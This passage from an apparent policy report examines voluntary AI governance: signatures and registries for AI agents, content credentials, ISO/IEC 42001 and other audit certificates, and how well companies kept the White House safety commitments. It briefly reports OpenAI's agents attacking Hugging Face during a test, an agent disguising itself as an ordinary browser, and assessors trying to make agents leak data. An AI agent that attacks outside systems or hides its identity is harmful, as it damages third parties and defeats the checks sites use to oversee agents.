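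The networks also control only a small part of what agents do. HUMAN Security found that 1.9 percent of agent requests in October 2026 went to checkout and payment pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. But Chan and colleagues would concentrate requirements on high-risk actions such as payments.

In June 2026 Google, Shopify and browser makers backed PACT, Cloudflare's new protocol for trust in AI agents (Montti, 2026, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). In November Cloudflare argued that nearly all of 14 problems that agents cause fall on websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). One problem is that a signature identifies the company behind an agent but not the customer using it. If one person spams a shop's contact form through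 Muse and the shop blocks Muse's signature, it also loses every other customer who uses Muse. Sites can now act on a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for a single account behind a shared agent. A new coalition plans to take agent identity to the IETF, but it has not named its members.

The code makes punishment more precise, but it may also make tracking easier, especially if an account has the same code at every website. Pairwise identifiers are meant to solve that problem.

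### How much agent traffic is signed

HUMAN Security verified Muse using signatures and its own research, but did not report how many requests it recognised by each method. Its October figures still allow a rough estimate of the share of agent requests that were signed on the websites it protects. Muse sent 59 percent of these requests and ChatGPT Agent sent 15.9 percent. If ChatGPT Agent still signs everything, at least about 16 percent were signed. If Meta had also signed all of Muse's requests, the share would have been at least about 75 percent. Segura gave no count of Meta's signed requests but saw only a small number, so the true share is probably much closer to 16 percent.

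That estimate leaves out crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk for search or training, because HUMAN doesn't count them as agents. DataDome does, and it recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta crawlers sent half of them. Browser-driven agents such as Muse and ChatGPT's made 58 million requests in September, less than 1 percent of the quarter's monthly average. With crawlers included, the share of signed requests could be tiny even if every browser agent signed, unless crawlers signed too.

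Both companies see only their customers' websites, and they disagree on the details. HUMAN ranked Muse ahead of ChatGPT Agent in September, while DataDome ranked ChatGPT's cloud browser first. Both also sell bot detection, so they profit from concern about unidentified agents. DataDome's threat researchers, for example, say that 80 percent of AI agents don't declare themselves properly, according to a press release by DataDome and Botify, an AI-search company. That figure doesn't estimate unsigned traffic, because an agent can declare its name without signing.

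It is also unclear how many websites check agents' signatures. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that DataDome sent ten types of simulated bot to popular websites. Of those sites, 65.3 percent detected none of the bots, and only 2.4 percent stopped or challenged all ten. The test did not involve signatures, but a site that lets simple scripts through is unlikely to treat an unsigned agent worse than a signed one.

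Google's advice to website owners also favours leniency. Because Google does not yet sign every request, it recommends that they continue to rely mainly on network addresses and names, and use signatures as a supplement. Where websites follow this advice, a company loses very little by not signing. In the earlier example, this kind of leniency doubled the share of websites that had to check signatures before signing was worthwhile.

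### ERC-8004, a registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to others. It defines three registries. In the identity registry, anyone who pays a small transaction fee can create an entry with a number and a link to a file describing the agent. Nobody approves the entry, and its owner can transfer it to someone else. The reputation registry stores reviews. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put it into service on the three largest networks by May 2026.

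This identifier scheme for AI agents has the most entries, though that alone does not show that it is the most successful. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 entries on three networks by 13 May. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 on 26 networks on 3 August. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put the total for blockchain-based AI markets at more than 550,000 by October.

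The growth is clear, but the counts are not directly comparable. Jin and colleagues used a public index, which lists about 10,000 fewer entries on the Base network in August than Xiong and colleagues had read from the blockchain in May. Entries don't normally disappear, so the index must count differently or miss some.

Jin and colleagues also counted the reviews on each network.

| Network | Registered identities | Share of all identities | Share of all reviews | Reviews per identity |
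|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 238,206 | 61.6% | 2.2% | 0.05 |
| Base | 40,591 | 10.5% | 79.5% | 10.3 |
| Ethereum | 29,172 | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| Celo | 9,701 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 2.8 |
| 22 other networks | 68,995 | 17.8% | 12.6% | 1.0 |

BNB Smart Chain has most of the entries but only about one review for every 20 agents. If people registered agents to build a reputation, the networks with the most entries should have many of the reviews. The chain's growth is therefore very little evidence of how useful the reputation system is.

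### Empty entries and doubtful reviews

Xiong and colleagues found that 53 percent of entries on Ethereum and 37 percent on Base had no link to a description. Hardly any owners who registered without a link added one after the first day. Only 3 percent of entries on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both a valid description file and at least one declared service. Together these entries represent about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent of the total across the three networks, and their declared services may not work.

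Many entries were created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions that each registered several agents produced 48 percent of entries, and the top 1 percent of wallets (blockchain accounts) owned 58.5 percent. BNB Smart Chain had almost no such batches, but two templates supplied most of its agents' descriptions. Mass registration is not always a sign of deception. A platform called Nookplot received nearly 7,000 entries on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate accounts, presumably its users'. Even so, the number of entries doesn't show how many people or organizations independently decided to join.

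The reviews are worse. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote 29,444 reviews, an average of 387 each. More than 98 percent of reviews on the three networks included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer used the agent.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for groups of reviewers under common control, for instance by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Without their reviews, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have none. The method can't prove fraud in each case, because a platform that sends starting money to its customers' wallets could produce a similar pattern. But even if half of the flagged reviewers on Base were honest, about 45 percent of all reviewers there would be fake.

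The scores would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest, because a reviewer can enter almost any number under almost any heading. Some rate agents from 0 to 5, some from 0 to 100, and others record an agent's revenue in dollars, so averaging these numbers is meaningless.

One reviewer can also outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. The typical fee for posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can review them from a second wallet.

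The ERC-8004 specification includes a warning against simply averaging all the reviews. The plan is for users to choose which reviewers to trust and for other companies to build better scoring systems from the raw data. According to Xiong and colleagues, nobody had yet built the system for rating reviewers that this plan depends on.

### Why a free registry can grow without earning trust

Registering an agent under ERC-8004 costs a few cents for fraudsters and honest developers alike, so an entry cannot work as a signal of quality. The low price also makes the registry grow quickly. Some owners may register agents that do nothing because they hope to sell the entries or qualify for rewards later.

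Also, nobody turns agents away for being unregistered. A shop that uses Cloudflare can block an agent without a valid signature, but an agent without an ERC-8004 entry can usually find other customers. The registry can grow without anyone consulting it, and because few people rely on it, few have a reason to clean it up.

Payments between agents have spread differently. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days on Base through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for small services automatically. The payments averaged 5.5 cents and totaled only about $639,000, but each one transferred money that the payer could have kept. Like MCP connections, payments are useful to both sides immediately, even if nobody else joins.

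Zhang and colleagues propose to make trust scarce by having each participant limit how much it will risk on each of the others. Payments must travel along chains of these limits. If honest participants are willing to risk a total of 20 on a fraudster's accounts, they can't have more than 20 at risk at any one time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more accounts that praise one another. In tests on a prototype, the limit held against 10,000 fake accounts, and a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents to approve. A typical x402 payment is about that size or smaller, so the protection would suit larger purchases.

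The system also needs an initial group of accounts that everyone assumes to be honest. Somebody has to choose them, so a registry that began without gatekeepers would still depend on a small group of them for its trust.

### Credentials for AI-generated content

Content credentials, unlike agent identifiers, are meant to show where a picture or video came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021.

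When a program that supports C2PA creates an image, it writes a short record of when the image was made, which tool made it, and whether that tool was an AI generator. It also computes a fingerprint of the image, a number that changes if anybody alters the image. The program then signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key, much as an agent signs a web request. A viewer's software can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If somebody edits the image in another program that supports C2PA, that program adds its own signed record to the earlier one. These records show the file's history, but they don't establish whether the image shows something true.

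A content credential is extra data attached to the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when they compress an uploaded picture. The picture then looks like the billions of others that never had a credential, so a viewer can't conclude anything from a missing one. Google's SynthID instead hides a faint pattern in the picture itself. Such a watermark survives more copying, but a viewer needs the right detector to find it.

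Viewers benefit from content credentials only if AI companies sign their content and platforms keep and display the record. Neither group has a strong incentive to go first, because the main beneficiaries are viewers who might otherwise be fooled, and they don't pay for the protection. Some makers gain directly, such as news photographers, who can use credentials to prove that a picture is genuine. But anyone who wants an AI-generated picture to pass as a photograph has a strong reason to remove them.

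Staufer and colleagues found that only 3 of the 30 agents supported watermarks on generated media, such as SynthID and C2PA, at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which attaches content credentials, and uploaded it to eight social media platforms. Only one platform told users that the video wasn't real. This was a test of one video, but it shows that platforms can fail to tell users a video is fake even when its generator attaches credentials.

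Whether content marking counts as voluntary depends partly on when it began. China has required both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, and the EU's labelling duties took effect in August 2026. A company that began marking content for Chinese or EU users after the relevant date was probably complying with the law. The 3 agents in the index may not all mark content voluntarily either, since China's rule had been in force for four months when the researchers closed their list, and 5 of the 30 agents came from Chinese companies.

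### What joining and staying out cost

| Scheme | What a member gains | Who checks | What happens to those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to existing tools at once | The tool's software, at every connection | They cannot connect in this way and need their own connectors |
| Web Bot Auth | Easier recognition, above all for agents in the cloud | Network and security companies | Websites fall back on older checks, and some may block them |
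| ERC-8004 | A cheap entry that can be transferred | Nobody at registration | Very little |
| Content credentials | Proof of origin, for makers who want it | Platforms, if they keep the record | Very little, unless a law applies |

MCP spread furthest among established products because it offers a useful connection, so its adoption did not depend on anyone penalizing those who stayed out. Web Bot Auth depends on a few companies that can put unsigned agents at a disadvantage, and so far they have used that power sparingly. ERC-8004 offers no useful connection and carries no penalty for staying out, so its only remaining attraction is its low price.

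Amazon sued Perplexity, and its main complaint was that Perplexity's Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser instead of as an agent, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026). Comet's share of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw fell from 41 percent in August to 3.6 percent in October. Much of that decline reflects the arrival of another agent, Muse, although Comet's own requests also fell by about 30 percent. HUMAN attributes the decline to users' preference for agents from companies they already know, so it shouldn't be treated as a penalty for Comet's failure to identify itself.

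The lawsuit may matter more. Srinivasan points out that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court tied liability for unauthorised computer access to whether someone had got past a closed gate, rather than broken a written rule. Website terms that tell agents to identify themselves are only a written rule, but a check that turns away agents without a valid signature looks much more like a gate. If courts accept that, an operator that disguises its agent to get past the check would risk a lawsuit as well as a block, and websites could create that risk without a new AI law.

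## Who buys AI audit certificates and who asks for them

A company that buys AI software has to judge the supplier before signing a contract, and many suppliers now offer an audit certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. CEPA calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark".

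### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists controls on matters such as data, suppliers and impact assessments. The company decides which controls apply to it and records its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. According to Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, companies that already follow ISO 27001, the information-security standard, can reuse many of their routines because the two standards have the same structure. Certification therefore costs these companies less.

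The standard sets no minimum level of safety. A company whose support chatbot gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time can pass the audit if it writes down why it accepts that rate, measures it every month and steps in when it reaches 7 percent. A company whose chatbot is wrong only 1 percent of the time can't pass if nobody there keeps records.

A company also chooses how much of its business the certificate covers. AWS's certificate, announced in November 2024, covers four named services. Perforce (2026), which makes tools for software developers, lists seven certified products and features. Mitsubishi Electric obtained a certificate in October 2026 for one platform that supports the use of AI across the group. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that makes software for hearing clinics, holds a certificate for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. All four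 can truthfully advertise that they are certified, but a customer has to read the scope to learn whether the certificate covers the product it is buying.

The reported scope of some certificates is implausibly broad. According to Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance*, the certificate held by Dubai's financial centre covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. An auditor almost certainly did not examine how each company uses AI, so their customers should not treat them as certified.

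### How an audit runs

Under ISO's general rules for certifiers, the first audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents and decide whether the company is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. The company has to correct serious failures before it can pass, and someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. After that, the certifier does a smaller "surveillance" audit at least once a year and a full one every three years.

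Auditdata's certificate shows that the company finished the current version of its Statement of Applicability on 12 March 2026, the on-site audit ended on 2 April, and the certifier made its decision on 9 April. The first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. An AI developer can release several new models in a year, so customers may rely on a certificate that is older than the product they use.

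Customers rarely see what the auditors found, because certifiers have to keep audit reports confidential unless the audited company agrees to release them. AWS, for example, reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, but customers cannot easily check this.

ISO/IEC 42006, the newer standard for certifiers, bars them from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. India's accreditation body, NABCB, quotes the rule in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to examine certifiers. The rule removes one conflict of interest, since a certifier could otherwise design a company's AI policies and then audit its own work. The client still pays for the audit, though, and can look for an easier auditor.

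Accredited certifiers are a recent development. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first one for this standard in 2025. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four by September 2026. Yet ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* reports that BSI was already describing the market as "crowded" when it won British and Dutch accreditation around the end of 2025. In March 2026 BSI added an American accreditation and announced that it was the first certifier in the world with all three (BSI, 2026), which suggests that certifiers compete over credentials much as their clients do.

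### How many certificates exist

The official count comes from the ISO Survey, which covers only certificates from accredited certifiers. The latest edition counts certificates valid at the end of 2025 and includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. The survey found more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001 (quality management), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (safety at work).

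These totals limit how many AI certificates there can be. The three largest standards account for about 2.95 million certificates, which leaves roughly 330,000 for all the others. Even if all of those were for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 would have only a fifth as many certificates as ISO 9001. The true number must be much lower, because the remainder includes the long-established information security standard. Perforce wrote in February 2026 that only a small percentage of organisations had announced a certificate, which is consistent with a low number, although a certified company benefits from appearing to be one of a few.

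Customers may have trouble looking up a particular certificate because Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, does not make certifiers use CertSearch, a public database run by accreditation bodies. According to DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, a certifier that uploads a client's details without written consent would break its duty of confidentiality. DAkkS also counts ISO/IEC 42001 among its "particularly sensitive" programmes, for which certifiers should consult the client and the authorities before publishing anything. A German certifier can still confirm a certificate to someone with a legitimate interest, such as a customer who has the certificate's number. Totals based on the database will miss certificates from Germany.

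### Schemes that assess a product

BSI's October 2026 schemes come closer to covering what a user might want to know. Its performance assessment covers finished applications, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents or answer questions from them. Biometric Update reports that BSI can test whether the answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abusive language. BSI tests the application because the same model can perform well in one company's product and badly in another's, depending on the data, instructions and filters each company adds.

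BSI's risk management assessment examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product. BSI assesses this against two voluntary documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk. This assessment leads to the BSI Mark of Trust. For the performance assessment, Biometric Update mentions only an evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. So a customer who sees the mark and wants to know how often the product is right has to ask for the performance report.

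AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance against agents' mistakes. Assessors check the audited company's controls and try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or inventing facts.

An assessor could be stricter if it also insures the companies it audits. Suppose an audit earns a fee of 20,000. A careful company's AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a claim for 1 million, and a careless company's agent has a 5 percent chance. An insurer that passes the careless company and charges it the careful company's premium expects to pay an extra 40,000 a year in claims, twice the audit fee. An ordinary certifier would keep the fee and pay none of the claims. The incentive to be strict is much weaker if another insurer pays the claims and the company that runs the standard earns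 a commission on each policy.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the company receives | What a customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI, within a scope it chose | Certificate | How any product behaves |
| BSI risk management assessment | How a company controls one product's risks | Certificate, report and Mark of Trust | How often the product fails |
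| BSI performance assessment | The output of one finished application | Evaluation of the results | How well the company will handle later changes |
| AIUC-1 | A company's controls and its agent's behaviour under attack | Certificate and access to insurance | How the agent handles situations outside the tests |

### What one company claimed

Sauce Labs runs a cloud service where other companies test their software. On 30 June 2026 it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Sauce AI, which includes tools that help write tests and interpret the results. NQA, a certifier accredited in Britain, did the audit. According to Sauce Labs (2026), the audit confirmed that the company develops and runs Sauce AI within a documented management system for risk, transparency, data governance and human oversight.

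Sauce Labs' chief executive called ISO/IEC 42001 "the highest bar in the industry" for proving that a company governs AI responsibly. The chief technology officer said the certificate confirms that the AI in the company's products is "transparent, accountable, and safe". The certificate supports "accountable" fairly well, since the standard requires a company to assign responsibilities and keep records. It gives much less support for "safe", because an audit of a management system does not measure how often Sauce AI writes a test that misses a serious fault. A bank that relies on these tests would probably want that figure, but the announcement doesn't include it. The announcement also omits what NQA found and which of the standard's controls Sauce Labs judged not to apply. Customers' security teams may learn more from the compliance documents that Sauce Labs invites them to review online.

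Certifiers are more careful with their wording. Auditdata's certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

Sauce Labs also says the certificate makes it easier to pass the security and compliance reviews that decide deals in banking, healthcare and the public sector. It names Bank of America, Walmart and Microsoft as customers but doesn't report that any of them asked for the certificate. All three were already customers when Sauce Labs announced the certificate, so they presumably signed up without it, though they may not have been buying Sauce AI then.

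### Customers' questionnaires

Large companies usually send suppliers a long questionnaire before they buy, and Snowflake reports that these now include questions about how the supplier governs AI. Snowflake promotes its own data platform as certified, so it benefits if readers think certificates matter. Its account is still plausible, and more modest than most, since it concedes that a certificate does not answer every technical question.

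When a customer's questionnaire asks about certification, a supplier without a certificate can describe its policies instead, but a certificate may be a cheaper way to answer. Suppose a certificate saves five hours of staff time per questionnaire, at 100 an hour, and costs 40,000 a year to obtain and keep. It then saves money for any supplier that receives more than 80 questionnaires a year, which is likely for a cloud company with thousands of business customers but not for a start-up with ten. This could explain why so many large companies hold certificates even if neither they nor their customers think certification makes AI safer.

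Companies that promote ISO/IEC 42001 often describe stronger pressure to get certified. Perforce believes that its customers will increasingly require the certificate. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, claims that about 70 percent of major buyers in technology, finance and healthcare already require certification for any contract that relies heavily on AI. It attributes the figure to a 2024 source called CertiGet but gives no sample or method. The figure is very hard to believe. AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, and it did so only in November 2024, so buyers with such a rule would have had almost no certified suppliers to choose from that year.

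The Cloud Security Alliance's written rules for its STAR for AI Level 2 badge used to require every company to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but they no longer do.

### Insurers, investors and rivals

Biometric Update reports growing interest from insurers and investors, but it names none that requires a certificate. In *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), Bureau Veritas, which sells the certificates, likewise describes growing expectations from customers, regulators and investors. The venture-capital survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite suggests that investors might find a certificate useful, not that they would refuse to invest without one.

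The best evidence so far that insurers ask for AI audit certificates is AIUC-1, a standard that a company set up with insurance in mind. However, that company sells insurance and is promoting its own standard. The evidence would be stronger if established insurers began to refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a company lacks a certificate.

Certified companies compete openly in their advertising. AWS was the first major cloud provider with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and Sauce Labs calls itself the first certified company dedicated to software quality. Integral Ad Science, which measures online advertising, holds ISO/IEC 42001 and two other marks for responsible or ethical AI, and claims in MarTech Series to be the only company in the world with all three.

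The first company in a market to get a certificate benefits more than those that follow. The second software-testing company with one, for example, can say only that it has caught up. If customers then begin to ask why a third company has none, the certificate will have changed from a way to stand out into a requirement. Otherwise, companies may stop paying for certificates once the novelty wears off.

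Some holders are not trying to win customers. In February 2026, Bahrain's Council of Representatives became the first legislature with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to its certifier, SGS, in *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). A parliament has no sales or competitors, so it more likely sought the certificate for prestige or to organise its own use of AI.

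Companies may also have internal reasons. A representative of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing risk, data security and privacy. A company with this motive might follow the standard without paying for an audit, so counts of certificates would not include it.

### What surveys show

The research firm FocalData ran the survey that BSI cites, in which 67 percent of business leaders favoured outside validation. Biometric Update does not report how many people FocalData asked or the exact question. BSI's own research found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI, and that 28 percent knew what data their companies used to train or run AI models. BSI presents these findings as a reason to seek help, but they also suggest that most buyers are badly placed to judge a certificate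 because they don't know what data their own AI uses.

Perforce quotes a report by the research firm EMA in which 62 percent of IT leaders named security and privacy among their top concerns about AI. These concerns are a plausible reason to want more information from suppliers, but they are not evidence that the leaders would choose a certified product or pay more for one.

Another survey asked why organisations use standards of any kind. IFAN, an international federation of standards users, received 861 responses in 2025, mostly from Europe and from small and medium-sized companies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, and cited regulation and suppliers' requirements as reasons for everyday use. This suggests that outside pressure is only part of the explanation.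 However, the survey was not about AI, and using a standard is much cheaper than buying a certificate for it. Organisations that find standards useful are also likely to be overrepresented in a survey of standards users, and CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations that publicised the survey, have an interest in showing that standards are useful.

In a 2022 study that predates ISO/IEC 42001, RAND Europe reviewed the literature, gathered ideas from experts online and interviewed people about labels, certificates and codes of conduct for AI. It found schemes in many countries, but many had not gained wide acceptance. The researchers thought that cost could put off companies, especially small ones, and that it would be hard to give companies a reason to join. Microsoft commissioned the study, but RAND Europe kept full editorial control. Microsoft has since obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

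None of these surveys asked people why they had turned down a certificate. They asked what would make people trust AI, what worries them or why they use standards. A survey of companies that considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against it would show more about the limits of voluntary adoption than another survey of its supporters.

### Cost and competing marks

CEPA expects small suppliers to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to be independent, which adds to this burden because a small company that needs help preparing must hire one firm for advice and another for the audit. A large company can prepare with its own compliance staff.

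European law may add a second expense. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC published a standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give them that presumption, so CEPA expects companies to adopt both. A small company that sells high-risk systems in Europe and can afford only one will probably choose the European standard for its legal benefit.

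The number of marks also makes each one harder to interpret. RAND Europe warned in 2022 that too many schemes could reduce trust, and companies have many more to choose from now. BSI, SGS and the German testing companies DEKRA, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland all offer AI assessments. Biometric Update warns that a readiness check, a technical test and a voluntary certificate are not interchangeable. It advises companies to ask who the assessor is, what they examine, which requirements they use and what the certificate will be recognised for.

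A company choosing an assessment can sensibly ask those questions, but a buyer comparing ten suppliers with ten different sets of marks would have to answer them for each mark, and may well accept any familiar name instead. Suppliers would then have little reason to choose the more demanding assessments. A few large buyers could prevent this by agreeing on a list of accepted marks, which would also save small suppliers from paying for several.

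### Access and AVERI's assurance levels

An auditor can assess only what the company shows it. Someone who tests a released chatbot from outside can find wrong answers but cannot see how the model behaves without its filters, or how the developer handles unreleased models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests. An assessor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would not have examined that test.

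Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of the most advanced models. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he and more than 30 researchers proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement. If developers published the level of each audit, customers could tell a brief outside test from a thorough investigation, both of which currently count as "independent testing".

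At its launch, the non-profit AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies, which suggests some support for audits inside those companies. Another funder, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain business if Brundage is right that insurers will demand audits.

### Could customers and insurers bring audits about?

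Brundage told Fortune that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, but he thinks the market could force them to, even without a law. He forecasts that large companies that use AI in critical parts of their business might refuse to buy an unaudited model. Insurance "moves fast," he said, and he forecasts that business interruption insurers might ask for an independent evaluation if a client relies heavily on AI, and that insurers of AI developers might do the same.

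A customer's threat to refuse AI without an audit certificate is credible only if it can buy from another supplier. A bank can easily replace one of fifty suppliers of meeting-notes software, but it has far fewer choices among the most advanced models. If no developer of those models has passed an audit above level 1, a bank that required a higher level would have none to buy. Demand would be more likely to grow after one developer had volunteered for a stricter audit, because customers could then prefer that developer without giving up advanced AI. The first developer would have to pay for the audit and risk a bad result before it knew whether customers cared.

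Insurers have a stronger reason to ask for audit certificates, since they pay when things go wrong. But they can also protect themselves by excluding AI from a policy or capping the payout, which is cheaper than arranging an audit. An insurer that covers business interruption mainly cares whether its client can keep working, so it has little reason to care if a model that serves the client well also helps someone else commit a crime.

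A developer's insurer would care about harm to outsiders only if courts hold the developer liable, and only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a disaster would cost 10 billion, the policy pays at most 500 million, and a 5 million audit would cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The audit would save society 50 million on average, ten times its cost. It would save the insurer only 2.5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. Neither would a developer that expected to lose no more than the insurer.

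## Safety pledges and optional government schemes

An audit that protects outsiders may be worth far more to society than to the developer, its customers or its insurer. A government could make up for this difference by requiring such audits. Governments that can't or won't do so have instead asked AI companies for public promises, or offered a benefit to companies that volunteer for outside checks. Most of the examples come from the United States, where the White House collected promises in 2023 and again in 2026, while states such as California began to build optional audit schemes.

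### What 16 companies did after promising

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have testers probe their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, to report what their models can and cannot do, to study the harm AI may do to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and assigned nobody to check that companies kept them.

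In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that followed the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting employees who might steal its weights. They then searched each company's reports, policies and blog posts up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, disagreed on 117, and settled those with their co-authors.

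The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, or 4 of the 30 points. Scores varied even more between individual promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body for sharing information | 16 |
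| Report which uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use such a body to share information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI's abilities and limits | 0 |

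Companies most often kept the promises that required little extra effort. A company that launches a model will describe its abilities anyway, because the description is also advertising. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing body because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. But only seven could show that they used any such body to share information about risks. The commitment to protect model weights was the most neglected, with an average score of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

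The commitment on AI-generated content appears to be the best kept, with an average score of 92 percent, but half of the companies got full scores because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies were scored on whether they had built or supported marking tools, so a company could score well even if social media platforms later removed the marks.

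### Selection, conduct and missing evidence

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The second group had only two months less to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, the order of signing helps identify which companies were already careful, but not whether signing made any of them more careful. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, scored 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. The Forum's help in carrying out such commitments may have improved its members' conduct, but they are also the largest developers and have more staff to write reports.

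Some low scores may be due to badly designed promises. The White House asked the same things of companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend writing promises for particular kinds of company, each with a stated goal and a description of the evidence that would show success.

A company may also have kept a commitment on which it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and may not be free to reveal what they told a government. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three questions about weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without helping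 a thief.

A point can also be misleading. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They had little choice, because the commitment only says that companies will work on "protecting children", which almost any company could claim to do.

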